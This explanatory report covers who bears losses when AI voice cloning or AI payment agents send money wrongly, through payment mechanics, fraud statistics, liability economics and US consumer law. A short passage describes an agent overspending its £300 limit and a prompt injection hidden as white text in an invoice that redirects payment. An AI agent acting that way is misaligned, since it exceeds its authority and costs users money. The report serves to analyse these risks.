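# Who bears the loss when AI impersonation or an AI agent moves money wrongly

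## How the money moves and who could bear the loss

Law, contract terms and industry rules determine who bears the loss when payment fraud sends money to the wrong person. The thief owes the money back, but thieves are hard to find and have usually moved it on, so the loss falls on the account holder, a bank, a shop or another firm involved in the payment. The law already distinguished authorised from unauthorised payments before generative AI. An authorised payment is one the account holder consented to, even if they were deceived into consenting. An unauthorised payment is one made without their consent, for example by a thief with stolen login details. AI makes both categories harder to apply, because a cloned voice can persuade a person to approve a payment, and an AI agent (software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps for a user) can make the payment itself.

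Whether anyone can get the money back depends largely on whether it moved by a push payment or a pull payment. In a push payment, such as a bank transfer, the payer tells their own bank to send the money. In a pull payment, such as a card purchase, the payee's side asks the payer's bank for the money.

### A bank transfer

Suppose a scammer uses voice-cloning software to phone a woman in Leeds in her son's voice. The caller says he has crashed a hire car and needs £5,000 tonight, and he reads out what he says are the garage's account details. This is an authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which the victim is deceived into sending a bank transfer to an account the scammer controls. Her money will travel over Faster Payments, the UK system for near real-time transfers.

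1. She types in the name, account details and amount. Her bank, the sending bank, asks the receiving bank whether the name matches the account, a check called Confirmation of Payee, and shows her the answer. She can still walk away.
2. She approves the payment with a passcode or fingerprint. The sending bank checks her identity and balance and scores the payment for fraud risk. It can warn her, telephone her, refuse, or hold the payment for up to four business days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.
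3. The sending bank transmits the payment through the central system. The receiving bank accepts or rejects it within seconds.
4. The receiving bank credits the account, and whoever controls that account can spend the money.
5. The two banks settle later, at set times on working days, by moving the net difference between what they owe each other across accounts at the Bank of England.

The payment becomes final at step 3. The banks settle later, but the payment can't be reversed then, because they have already set aside cash to cover what they will owe. After step 3, the sending bank can only ask the receiving bank to freeze and return whatever is left. Instant payment systems in other countries share this design, except that some settle each payment individually, which leaves the payer no better off.

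The caller can get past the name check by giving the account's real name and saying it belongs to the garage owner. According to *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, the yearly count from UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, name checks and warnings may help to catch scams that divert a payment from someone the victim meant to pay. A victim who believes in a fake investment is likely to pay despite them.

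### A card payment

Now suppose she buys a £400 flight by card. The airline's payment firm, the acquirer, sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued her card. The issuer checks the card, the available money and the fraud risk, perhaps asks her for a one-time passcode, and approves or declines. Approval reserves the £400 but doesn't move it, so the airline can still cancel and let the reservation lapse. Next the airline submits the transaction, the network works out what each bank owes, and the issuer pays the acquirer, which pays the airline. That usually takes a day or more.

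Even then, the payment may not be final. The airline may refund it. If it doesn't, she can dispute the charge with her issuer, typically within about 120 days. The issuer can then start a chargeback, a reversal under card-network rules that can move the loss from the issuer to the merchant's side. The acquirer takes the money out of the airline's account. The airline can contest this with evidence, and if the two sides cannot agree, the network decides. If the airline has become insolvent in the meantime, the acquirer bears the loss.

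All of this works because the merchant is a known business that has agreed to it by contract and has future takings to deduct from. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a client note from the US law firm Goodwin, the merchant bears the loss in practice under American credit card rules when a customer disputes goods as not accepted or not delivered as agreed, and a merchant with too many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its card processing. But a chargeback takes nothing from a thief, so if someone buys a laptop with a stolen card number, the shop may lose both the laptop and the payment for it.

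### Why the money is hard to get back

The £5,000 transfer goes to a mule account, one used to receive and pass on stolen money, rather than to such a merchant. The holder may be an accomplice or a student who rented out the account for a fee, or the account may be in the name of an invented person. Within minutes the scammer can split the sum and send it to accounts at several other banks, and from there into cryptocurrency, cash or a foreign account. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the UK's Payment Systems Regulator, uses the term "second-generation mule" for an account that receives money from another mule rather than from the victim. Each transfer between accounts is a new instant payment, as final as the one before. A bank further down the chain often has no reason to act until another bank alerts it.

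Recovering the money therefore depends on speed. British banks run a shared platform that, according to UK Finance, lets a firm open a case in real time and alert the other firms that have received the money. In the United States, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) does similar work. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 3,900 incidents in which the center's recovery team asked banks to freeze funds. Thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%.

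That rate is impressive, but it covers a small and probably favourable group of cases, since the team needs prompt reports and usable bank details. PPC Land's *AI linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* reports that all losses reported to the centre in 2025 came to $20.9 billion, so the frozen money was about 3% of the total. Frozen money has not necessarily been returned. Tracing is also getting harder. The FBI describes account takeovers with 50 or more simultaneous transactions to different recipients at multiple banks.

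Many victims discover the scam only after there is no money left to freeze, so any compensation has to come from someone other than the thief. The average romance scam in the UK figures involved 9.7 payments, and people caught in romance or investment scams can take years to realise it. UK firms returned £354.3 million of the £576.4 million lost to APP scams in 2025, but UK Finance combines refunds from the victim's bank with money recovered from recipients' accounts, so the total doesn't show how much came from thieves.

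### Two ways AI enters

In the first case, someone uses AI to deceive a person or a bank's identity check. The person may be a parent on the phone or an employee on a video call, as when the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million to deepfaked colleagues. For identity checks, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, two fraud-detection vendors that contributed a foreword to UK Finance's report, describe criminals opening accounts with deepfakes and "selfie injections", which feed fabricated images into the check in place of live camera images. The vendors sell defences against these attacks and don't count them, so their account is evidence only that the method exists. The method matters for liability because an account opened this way can serve as a mule account, so the same technology can supply both the voice on the phone and the account the victim pays.

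Some payments that result from deception are unauthorised. If the caller persuades the woman in Leeds to read out a one-time passcode and then makes the payment himself, the payment may count as unauthorised. Quite different rules may then apply, even though the phone call was much the same for her.

In the second case, an AI agent can make payments because the user has given it card details or access to an account. No one needs to deceive a human for the money to go astray. Payments by an agent can go wrong in four ways.

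- The agent makes a mistake. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as specified, with one hour in which to change planes, clear customs and recheck the bags.
- The agent pays beyond its instructions. Told to spend at most £300 on a hotel, it takes a non-refundable room at £450 because the cheaper ones have gone.
- Someone manipulates the agent by prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material it reads. An agent asked to pay a builder's invoice finds white text on a white background with a different account number, and pays that account.
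- An impostor poses as the user's agent. A thief's software presents stolen credentials to a shop and places an order, while the user's real agent has done nothing.

A mistake can be hard to distinguish from an excess of authority. The traveller could argue that a usable connection was an implicit condition of the booking, and that the agent therefore exceeded its instructions. The chance of recovering the money depends more on who received it than on this distinction. After a bad booking, an identifiable airline or hotel has the money and may refund it. After an injection or an impersonation, a thief has the money or the goods, and a bank transfer will have started moving through the same chain of mule accounts.

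### Who could bear the loss

At least eight kinds of party could have to pay. Two are new to payments: the developer, which builds the AI model or tool, and the deployer, which offers or runs it in a product or business. One company can be both.

| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | The call, message or advert, the reason for the payment, any warnings | Whether to approve, whether to ring the son back, how soon to report, what powers to give an AI agent |
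| Sending bank | The customer's payment history, device and behaviour, but rarely the conversation behind the payment | Warnings, limits, holds and refusals |
| Receiving bank | Who opened the account, and how money enters and leaves it | Checks at account opening, holds on incoming money, freezes |
| Merchant | The order, the delivery address, sometimes that software placed the order | Whether to accept the order, when to ship, whether to refund |
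| Online platform or telephone company | The advert, profile or seller, or the origin and pattern of calls, but usually not the payment | Checks on advertisers and sellers, removal of adverts, blocking of numbers |
| Developer | How the model behaves in tests and on the developer's own service, but little about one payment in another firm's product | Training, safeguards against voice cloning and prompt injection, terms of access |
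| Deployer | The user's instructions, and the agent's actions and reading if it keeps logs | Spending limits, approval steps, which accounts and tools the agent can reach |
| Insurer | Answers on the application form and past claims, nothing live | Price, exclusions, security conditions |

The party that pays first may not bear the final loss. A bank that has refunded a customer may have recourse, which is a right to recover some or all of the money from another party. An insurer that has paid a claim may pursue whoever caused the loss.

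The information that helps detect fraud is spread across several companies. The sending bank knows that £5,000 is an unusual sum for this customer, the telephone company may know that the call came from a suspicious source, and the receiving bank knows that the account is two weeks old. Sharing this information seems to help. When UK Finance shared intelligence with a major online platform, the platform's detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%. Mobile networks now also send banks live warning signals.

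Whether platforms and telephone companies should also pay is disputed. UK Finance, which represents the banks, wants technology and telecoms firms to contribute, and says banks are the only sector that has to reimburse customers. Its main evidence is that 66% of APP cases in 2025 began online and another 17% through telecoms. Online cases made up only 32% of losses by value, because so many were low-value purchase scams, while telecoms cases made up 28%. The figures are based on what victims told their banks about closed cases. UK Finance cannot check individual cases and accepts that the figures are not definitive. The origin of 24% of the losses is unknown.

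### The scale of the losses

UK Finance counted £1.28 billion of UK payment fraud in 2025. Unauthorised fraud made up £703.4 million of that, in 3.81 million cases averaging about £184. Most of it was card fraud, and banks refund almost all of it. Authorised push payment (APP) scams accounted for £576.4 million in only 248,070 cases, about £2,300 each, and £460.9 million of that went over Faster Payments. Banks also stopped £1.68 billion of attempted unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every pound attempted. There is no matching figure for APP scams, where the genuine customer gives the instruction.

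Losses rose again in the first half of 2026. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports APP losses of £316 million, up 22% on a year earlier, and unauthorised losses of £343.5 million, down 2%. UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the case, which for an investment scam may be long after the money left, so the rise in APP losses may partly reflect earlier scams. Frontier Economics, which counts by the date of the scam and covers a narrower set of payments, found that APP fraud fell in the year after October 2024. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High*, reported more than 220,000 filings to the UK's National Fraud Database between January and June, a record for a first half, driven by account takeover and identity fraud.

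Almost none of this data records whether AI played a part. UK Finance sorts APP scams into eight types by the story the victim was told, and the published breakdowns do not identify the tools scammers used. In 2025, losses fell in the types where cloned voices might seem most likely. Losses to scammers posing as police or bank staff fell 18% to £55.5 million, and losses to fake chief executives fell 53% to £5.6 million. Losses to investment scams, which can use deepfaked celebrities in adverts, rose 40% to £221.5 million. Without data on the tools used, these changes are not enough to draw conclusions about AI.

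In the United States, the FBI received 22,364 complaints with AI-related information in 2025, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of this, and "distress" calls like the one the woman in Leeds received accounted for just over $5 million. These figures are uncertain. The "AI Related" tag, which the FBI calls a descriptor, can be added only after a complaint has another crime type, and the count depends on victims who noticed or suspected AI and mentioned it, so it can miss the most convincing voice clones. The FBI notes that investment scams as a whole cost more than $8 billion, and infers that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That is plausible, but the totals do not show how much of the difference involved AI.

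Payments by AI agents are even harder to find. Neither UK Finance nor the FBI has a category for them, so both would count a hijacked agent's transfer among ordinary scams and stolen-card purchases, if anyone reported it.

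## How an allocation of losses changes what each party does

A firm that has to cover fraud losses has more reason to prevent fraud, so a rule about who bears a loss can change how many losses there are. Economists and lawyers developed most of the theory for car crashes, factory smoke and a sunken barge before anyone applied it to payments.

### The least-cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), wrote that the goal of accident law is to reduce the combined costs of accidents and of avoiding them as much as a society fairly can. Because precautions also cost money, the goal isn't to prevent every accident. Calabresi counted three kinds of cost: the harm itself and the precautions against it, the extra hardship when a loss falls on someone who can't absorb it, and the expense of running courts and settling claims.

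His best-known idea is the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply. If that party has to pay for the loss, it will prevent it whenever prevention costs less than paying, and nobody else has to spend more to prevent it. That party may not be the one that seems most to blame. Suppose the bank that held the mule account in the £5,000 scam could have caught it with a £5 check, while the woman in Leeds could have caught it only by doubting what sounded like her own son. The bank is then the least-cost avoider, although she approved the payment.

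Public Citizen's *Should banks bear the burden of Zelle scams?* applies this test to Zelle, an American instant-transfer service. The consumer group points out that scammers can deceive even fairly careful customers, and that one customer's care does not protect others. It answers "Maybe" to whether banks could prevent the loss most cheaply, since a scammer needs a bank account to receive the money.

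The argument for placing the loss on the "cheapest avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost, works best when that party's precautions would make everyone else's pointless. Payment fraud is rarely like that. A platform can remove a fake advert that no bank will ever see, and a receiving bank can notice a mule account that takes money from victims of many different adverts. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* concludes that in card payments it is "highly unlikely" that any one person or institution is the cheapest avoider, so it calls for coordination along the whole chain. Online platforms belong in that chain too. *Least-Cost Avoiders in Online Fraud and Abuse* (Edelman, 2010) argues that system operators could prevent or reduce much of the fraud that web users suffer. If several firms ought to act, a good rule for allocating losses has to make acting worthwhile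 for each of them.

### When a precaution pays

In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose from a pier in New York harbour and sank while its attendant was away. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) considered whether the owner had been careless to leave it unattended. He reasoned that omitting a precaution was careless if its burden, B, was less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the injury the accident would cause, L (B < P × L). Lawyers call this the Hand formula.

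A precaution usually prevents only some accidents, so it is worth taking if it costs less than the amount by which it reduces the expected loss. A firm deciding what to spend makes the same comparison but counts only the part of the loss that it will bear.

Let L be the loss, p the chance that it happens, and s the share that the firm bears. Without the precaution, the firm expects to pay s × p × L. Now suppose a precaution costs c and lowers the chance of loss by d. With it, the firm expects to pay s × (p − d) × L, plus c. The precaution is cheaper for the firm only if

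s × d × L > c.

A precaution is worthwhile for everyone taken together when the loss it is expected to prevent, d × L, exceeds its cost, c. A firm that bears only a share s of the loss compares c with s × d × L instead, so it will skip some precautions that cost less than the fraud they would stop.

Suppose it costs a sending bank £10 to phone a customer about a £5,000 payment, and the call lowers the chance of a scam by half a percentage point. The call prevents £25 of expected loss. A bank that bears the whole loss will make the call, and so will a bank that bears half, since £12.50 is more than £10. A bank that bears a third saves only £8.33 and won't call. The smallest share that makes a precaution worthwhile is its cost divided by the expected loss it prevents, which is 40% here.

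When a firm can buy precautions in any amount, such as more staff to review suspicious payments, its share of the loss affects how much it spends. A firm that bears the whole loss keeps spending until another pound would prevent only a pound of fraud, while one that bears half stops earlier, when another pound would still prevent £2 of fraud.

Firms also have reasons besides liability to prevent fraud, such as their reputation and the cost of answering complaints. These act like an addition to s × L and help explain why banks take precautions even against losses that the law leaves with the customer.

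### The same losses under five rules

In this invented example, scams cost £500,000 a year. The sending bank can stop 30% of them for £60,000, the receiving bank can stop another 30% for £60,000, and an online platform can stop another 20% for £30,000. Each precaution catches different scams, so all three together stop 80%. Nothing can stop the other 20%.

| Who pays for the scams | Who takes precautions | Remaining losses | Cost of precautions | Total |
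|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three firms | Nobody | £500,000 | £0 | £500,000 |
| The sending bank | The sending bank | £350,000 | £60,000 | £410,000 |
| The two banks, half each | Both banks | £200,000 | £120,000 | £320,000 |
| All three firms, a third each | The platform | £400,000 | £30,000 | £430,000 |
| Each firm, for the scams it failed to stop | All three firms | £100,000 | £150,000 | £250,000 |

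Adding the platform to the two-way split raises the total cost because it reduces each bank's share of the losses. A bank's precaution costs £60,000 and prevents £150,000 of scams. With a half share, the bank saves £75,000 by taking the precaution, but with a third it saves only £50,000, so it stops. The platform starts to act, because a third of the £100,000 it can prevent is slightly more than the £30,000 its precaution costs. Losing the two banks' precautions adds £180,000 net and gaining the platform's saves £70,000 net, so the total rises by £110,000.

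No division of the losses, even an uneven one, would get all three firms to act. Each of the two banks will act only if it bears more than 40% of the losses, and the platform only if it bears more than 30%, which adds up to more than 110%. A regulator could get all three to act by adding fines, so that together they face more than the loss itself.

Making the least-cost avoider pay for everything doesn't work well here either. That party is the platform, which can prevent a pound of losses for 30p, compared with 40p for the banks. But when the platform bears all the losses, no one else acts to prevent fraud, and the total is £430,000.

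The last rule does best because it doesn't divide a loss that one firm could have prevented. If the sending bank doesn't take its precaution, it pays the full £150,000 that the precaution would have saved.

A mixed rule could reach the same £250,000. The banks could split the losses equally, then recover from the platform the losses from scams it failed to stop. Each bank would still save £75,000 by spending £60,000, and the platform would save £100,000 by spending £30,000. The banks would have to prove fault only against the platform.

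### What it costs to prove fault

Under the last rule, someone has to work out which firm could have stopped each scam. The rule is £70,000 a year better than the equal split between the banks, before counting the cost of investigations and disputes. Even with every precaution in place, £100,000 of scams get through, and their victims have good reason to claim that some firm was at fault. At the average UK loss of about £2,300 for an APP scam, that is roughly 43 cases a year, so the advantage disappears if each costs more than about £1,600 to decide. A dispute with two banks and a platform could cost that much. A fixed checklist of duties would make cases cheaper to decide, but it might leave out precautions that would have worked.

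Some victims will also fail to prove a fault that did occur. If they succeed in only a fraction q of such cases, a careless bank expects to pay q × £150,000, so the £60,000 precaution is not worthwhile for it when q is below 40%. The platform stops taking its own precaution when q falls below 30%, and by then the total is back at £500,000.

This could easily happen if victims have to sue. *The Code, the Consumer, and the Institutional Structure of the Common Law* (Rubin, 1997) makes that argument about the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for American state law on cheques and many other commercial matters. Consumers have to enforce the code through private lawsuits, so many never sue, and those who do face a business that will spend more on the case. One remedy is to make the firm pay unless it can show that it took the precaution. That should raise q, because the firm has the records.

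Rubin had considered these costs in an earlier article with the economist Robert Cooter, *A Theory of Loss Allocation for Consumer Payments* (1987), which applied the economics of accidents to payments. They used three principles: loss spreading favours placing a loss on whoever can divide it among many people, loss reduction favours whoever can reduce it most cheaply, and loss imposition favours rules that are cheap to apply. They concluded, as quoted in Facciolo's *Unauthorized Payment Transactions and Who Should Bear the Losses* (2008), that the bank should pay if only the bank can reduce the loss. If the consumer can reduce it too, they recommend "strict and divided liability, with a relatively low limit on the consumer portion", where "strict" means that liability doesn't depend on who was careless.

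Cooter and Rubin wrote about a customer and a financial institution, though, and liability is easier to divide between two parties than among three or four, as the example shows. Their case for strict rules is strongest when proof is expensive and few firms need an incentive, so it is weaker for a scam that passes through a platform, a telephone company and two banks.

Firms that share responsibility may also argue about whose failure came first. A receiving bank could claim that the sending bank should have stopped the scam before it reached the receiving bank. *Managing cascading disruptions through optimal liability assignment* (2024) models a chain in which one party's failure can cause the next party to fail. In its solution, a party that fails later still pays something, because it might have failed anyway, but no more than if it had failed first. Suppose the receiving bank would owe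 £1,000 for a failure that began with it, and the rule charges later parties 40% of what they would owe for failing first. If the failure began at the sending bank, the receiving bank pays £400, and the sending bank pays the other £600 as well as its own losses. The receiving bank therefore still has some reason to be careful even when the sending bank has been careless.

### Why firms may not bargain their way to a better result

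So far each firm has acted alone, but firms can also pay each other to take precautions. If the sending bank bears all £500,000, it could offer the receiving bank £80,000 to take the precaution that costs it £60,000. Both would gain, since the sending bank would avoid £150,000 of losses. A similar deal with the platform would reduce the total to £250,000, the same as under the best rule in the table.

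This reasoning comes from *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960). Coase, an economist, argued that when a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, the harm is reciprocal, because protecting the neighbours harms the factory. He therefore objected to the usual question of how to restrain the factory. In payments, holding a suspicious transfer protects a possible victim but harms an honest customer who needs the money to arrive today. Later economists developed his discussion of negotiated solutions into the Coase theorem. Roughly, if bargaining costs nothing and nobody is short of money, the parties will reach the efficient result whoever has the legal rights at the start.

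Coase did not set out to offer a theorem. According to Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, he used costless negotiation as little more than a convenient fiction to expose errors in the economics of his day. The assumption plainly fails in payments. A sending bank doesn't know in advance which receiving bank a scammer will use, so it would need agreements with all of them and a way to check that they complied. Each sending bank would also prefer that the others pay for better checks on mule accounts, because those checks protect everyone.

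Card networks come closer to Coase's fiction because every bank and merchant that joins accepts the same rules. But Levitin (2011) argues in *Private Disordering* that card fraud rules reflect market power more than efficient bargaining. He proposes that regulators coordinate card security through a body that represents everyone in the network and enforce antitrust law against limits on how merchants can price card payments. The Chicago Fed's *An examination of the fraud liability shift* finds that reducing total fraud is often not the main purpose of the laws and network rules that allocate fraud losses.

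Customers are in an even weaker position. The Uniform Commercial Code's rules on cheques are mostly defaults, which a customer and a bank can change by contract, so in theory a customer could negotiate better terms. *Return on Political Investment* (Termini, 2006) explains that customers don't do this because the terms are complicated and deal with events that most of them never experience, so they don't consider the terms when choosing a bank. Termini concludes that the defaults work almost like mandatory rules, which gives banks good reason to lobby over them.

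### Careless customers

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. A customer who expects a full refund bears a share s of zero, so by the incentive condition we would expect her to take no precautions. She might skip the call back to her son, or put money into a dubious investment because the bank will cover the loss if it fails. A dishonest customer could invent a scam with a friend and share the refund.

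In the example, the equal split between the banks costs £320,000 and no liability costs £500,000. If refunds made customers careless, attempted scams would have to rise by 90%, from £500,000 to £950,000, before the split lost its advantage, assuming the banks' precautions still cost the same and stopped the same proportion. A rise that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one would be enough if the precautions prevented less fraud for the same cost.

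Customers who can get refunds may still take care. Facciolo quotes Ronald Mann, another legal scholar, who suggests that customers stay careful because reversing a charge is a hassle, because they doubt the bank will pay, or because they don't know their rights. Facciolo objects that customers can still prevent some losses by reading their statements, and he thinks many don't read them. His example is a couple who paid $75 a month to a pornography website for five years without noticing. But the couple were bearing that loss themselves, so the example is also evidence that bearing losses doesn't necessarily make people check their statements.

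Scams are an extreme case of this problem. A mother who believes her son has crashed a car isn't weighing the chance of a refund. Liability can influence her only if she suspects a scam, or if it leads her to form habits beforehand, such as using a family password.

Bearing a small share of the loss may be enough to encourage those habits. Suppose that ringing her son back takes £1 worth of the woman's time and lowers the chance of losing the money by five percentage points. If she bears only the first £100 of a loss, the call is worth £5 to her. This supports Cooter and Rubin's low limit on what the customer pays, because her most useful precautions take little effort and she doesn't need to risk £5,000 to find them worthwhile. American law on debit cards uses a similar idea. Facciolo describes a $50 limit on what the customer pays for unauthorised transfers, which rises to $500 if she is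 slow to report a lost card and the bank proves that a prompt report would have prevented the loss.

Evidence on how much refunds affect customers' carelessness is still limited, but authorised push payment (APP) fraud in the UK fell in the year after refunds became compulsory in October 2024, which is evidence against a large increase in carelessness.

### Firms that can't pay

A firm is judgment-proof when it owes more than it owns. Liability has less effect on such a firm, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose.

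Suppose the receiving bank in the example is a small payment company with £80,000. Under the equal split it owes £100,000 if both banks take their precautions, and £175,000 if only the sending bank does. It can't pay either amount, so spending £60,000 on checks wouldn't keep it solvent. It therefore has no financial reason to spend anything on them, and may as well grow quickly and hope its losses are low that year. The sending bank or the victims then bear the losses it can't pay.

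A small firm may be judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay the losses it is liable for, and a start-up that offers an AI agent could be in this position. Regulators can require such firms to hold more capital or buy insurance. They can also make a larger partner pay when a small firm fails, as a card acquirer does for an insolvent airline, which gives the partner a reason to choose its clients carefully. Insurance helps only if the insurer can observe the firm's precautions and charge less for them. Otherwise the insured firm has moral hazard of its own, since it pays the same premium whether or not it checks its accounts.

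### Higher prices and blocked payments

Banks can pass the cost of fraud on to customers by raising fees or paying less interest on savings, and they can close accounts that look risky. In the example, the equal split costs the two banks £320,000 for refunds and precautions. If they have 100,000 customers between them and pass all of it on, each customer pays £3.20 a year.

A bank that passes on the cost of refunds still has an incentive to prevent fraud, because if it prevents more than its rivals, its costs are lower and it can keep the difference or charge less. But the people who pay may not be the ones who benefit. Card rewards raise a similar issue, because merchants pay the fees that fund them and may raise prices for everyone. *Who Pays for Payments?* (Egan, Matvos and colleagues, 2026) studies how this moves money between consumers. Refunds for scams could likewise make people who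 never invest online pay for those who do. A bank may also refuse accounts to elderly customers or newly arrived students if it decides they are too expensive to protect.

A more serious flaw in the incentive condition is that c includes only the firm's own costs, so it omits the cost to customers when genuine payments are blocked or delayed. Suppose the sending bank's £60,000 system prevents £150,000 of scams but also delays genuine payments, at a cost of £20 each to the customers affected. The system is worthwhile only if it delays fewer than 4,500 payments. With 5,000 delays, the total cost is £160,000, which exceeds the losses prevented. The bank will still use the system, even if it bears only half the scam losses, because it spends £60,000 to save itself £75,000 and its customers bear the £100,000 cost of the delays.

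Liability can produce too much caution as well as too little. A bank that pays for every scam it misses but nothing for the genuine payments it blocks will tend to block too many payments. Losing frustrated customers discourages this somewhat, and a regulator could discourage it further by limiting how long a bank may hold a payment or requiring it to compensate people for unjustified delays.

### Losses that victims can't absorb

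All the totals in the example treat a pound lost by a victim as equal to one lost by a bank. This simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out the hardship that Calabresi counted as a cost. Losing £2,300 can mean missed rent or an abandoned operation for a victim, while 100,000 bank customers sharing the same loss would hardly notice 2.3p each.

Card networks routinely practice what economists call loss spreading. *SoK* (2026), a survey of stablecoins (digital tokens designed to hold a steady value), contrasts card networks, which pool the risk of fraud through guarantees and common rules, with stablecoin systems, which largely leave that risk with the user. A careful stablecoin user may pay less in fees, but she bears a large loss alone.

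Spreading losses can change which rule is best. Under the fault rule, victims bear the £100,000 lost to scams that nobody could have stopped, and firms spend £150,000 on precautions. Under the equal split, victims get all their money back and banks pay £320,000. Even if proving fault costs nothing, the equal split is better when losing £1 harms a victim more than losing £1.70 harms a bank. If the harms are equal, so are the two rules.

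Lawmakers could also combine those two rules, keeping the fault rule for scams that a firm could have stopped and making the banks refund the rest. The banks' incentives would stay the same, because no precaution affects the remaining £100,000. According to James Steven Rogers, whom Facciolo also quotes, the American law of forged cheques reflects the principle that the providers of a payment system, rather than its users, should bear the losses that nobody could have prevented. But someone would still have to decide which losses those were, unless the banks refunded every victim first and argued about fault among themselves afterwards.

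## Why the law first asks whether the customer authorised the payment

When an account holder wants to recover a payment that went to a thief, the first legal question in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union is whether she consented to it. If she didn't, the bank generally has to refund her, less a small deduction. If she did, even because of a lie, she generally bears the loss unless a special scheme lets her recover it. Lawmakers wrote this test for lost cards and stolen PINs, where it is usually easy to apply. But a thief with a cloned voice can take the same money either with her consent or without it.

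### One thief, two payments

Suppose the scammer in Leeds can choose between two methods.

In the first, he clones the woman's voice from a video she posted online and phones her bank. The bank compares the caller's speech with a voiceprint, a stored numerical description of the customer's voice. The clone passes this check. He gives her date of birth, has the bank register his phone for mobile banking, and sends £5,000 to a mule account while she is asleep.

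In the second, he clones her son's voice and phones her with the story about the hire car. She sends the £5,000 herself.

The first method has worked in tests. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox, writing for Motherboard, got into his own Lloyds Bank account by playing the phone line a synthetic copy of his voice. The only other thing he needed was his date of birth. Some voice checks also run a program to detect signs of synthetic speech. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner, computer scientists at the University of Waterloo, removed those signs from cloned speech and reported success rates of up to 99% within six tries in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023). A clone could therefore beat the voice checks of 2023, though these tests don't measure how often thieves do it.

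| | The thief pays, using her voice | She pays, believing she is helping her son |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The bank, if she reports in time, though courts disagree about online wires | The customer |
| United Kingdom | The bank | The customer under the general law, but usually the banks under the reimbursement rules for domestic transfers |
| European Union | The bank | The customer |

### Regulation E

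The main American rule is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 (EFTA) for consumer accounts. It defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by people to whom the consumer has given access, an exception that matters mainly for AI agents.

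The word "actual" matters when a thief clones a customer's voice. Sounding like her gives him only the appearance of authority, so the payment is unauthorised even if the bank honestly believed it was talking to her. Her protection is slightly less certain if he asks a bank employee to send the money during the call, because Regulation E covers telephone transfers only if the bank offers them under a written plan. A brochure describing the service counts as a written plan, so most customers with telephone banking should be protected.

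EFTA also puts the burden on the bank to prove that the customer authorised the transfer or, if she didn't, that it has met the conditions for charging her part of the loss. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits her account in the meantime.

The customer's share of the loss depends on how quickly she reports the problem. In *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, Benton (2025) explains the limits on her liability when a thief has used an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of getting into the account.

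| When she tells the bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the first unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500 for the earlier transfers, plus all the transfers made after the 60 days and before she reports |

To hold the customer liable for the higher amounts, the bank also has to prove that a prompt report would have prevented the later transfers. Suppose a customer learns on Monday that her debit card is gone and tells the bank on Friday. The thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday. She owes $50 of the first transfer and $450 of the second, $500 in total. If the thief takes the $600 on Tuesday and the $100 on Thursday, she owes only $150, because a timely report would have prevented only the $100 transfer.

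The woman whose voice the thief cloned would probably owe nothing at first. A bank can apply the $50 and $500 limits only to an access device that the customer has accepted, and she never accepted the mobile login that the bank gave the thief. Benton explains that when no access device is involved, the customer is not liable for transfers made up to the 60th day after the bank sends the statement. She could still lose money if she ignored her statements and the thief kept making transfers after that day.

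Carelessness doesn't raise any of these limits. A customer who writes her PIN on her card has the same protection as one who memorises it, and the bank can't change this by contract. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a transfer is also unauthorised if the thief got the card or code from the customer through fraud or robbery. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, said in a 2021 FAQ that this includes transfers made by a caller who poses as the bank and tricks a customer into giving him her login or a texted code.

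In the second version of the scam, she makes the transfer herself, so it fails the first condition of the definition. Regulation E gives her no refund, even though the caller deceived her, and she loses the whole $5,000. Suing the bank for failing to notice the scam may not help either. Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit* reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim that Citibank had ignored red flags while scammers took nearly $4 million from a man's family trusts.

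### New York v. Citibank

Even when the customer plainly didn't make a payment, Regulation E may not cover it if the thief sent it by wire, a bank-to-bank transfer over a network such as Fedwire. The commercial law that has traditionally governed wires doesn't require a bank to refund an unauthorised one if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to (Mayer Brown, 2025). If a court accepted the voice check as part of such a procedure, the woman could bear the loss even though she never made the call.

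New York's attorney general is challenging this in a lawsuit against Citibank over thefts from customers' accounts. She alleges that the bank's online security was inadequate and that it unlawfully refused refunds. The dispute is about a clause in EFTA that excludes transfers made through a service that moves money between banks and is "not designed primarily to transfer funds on behalf of a consumer".

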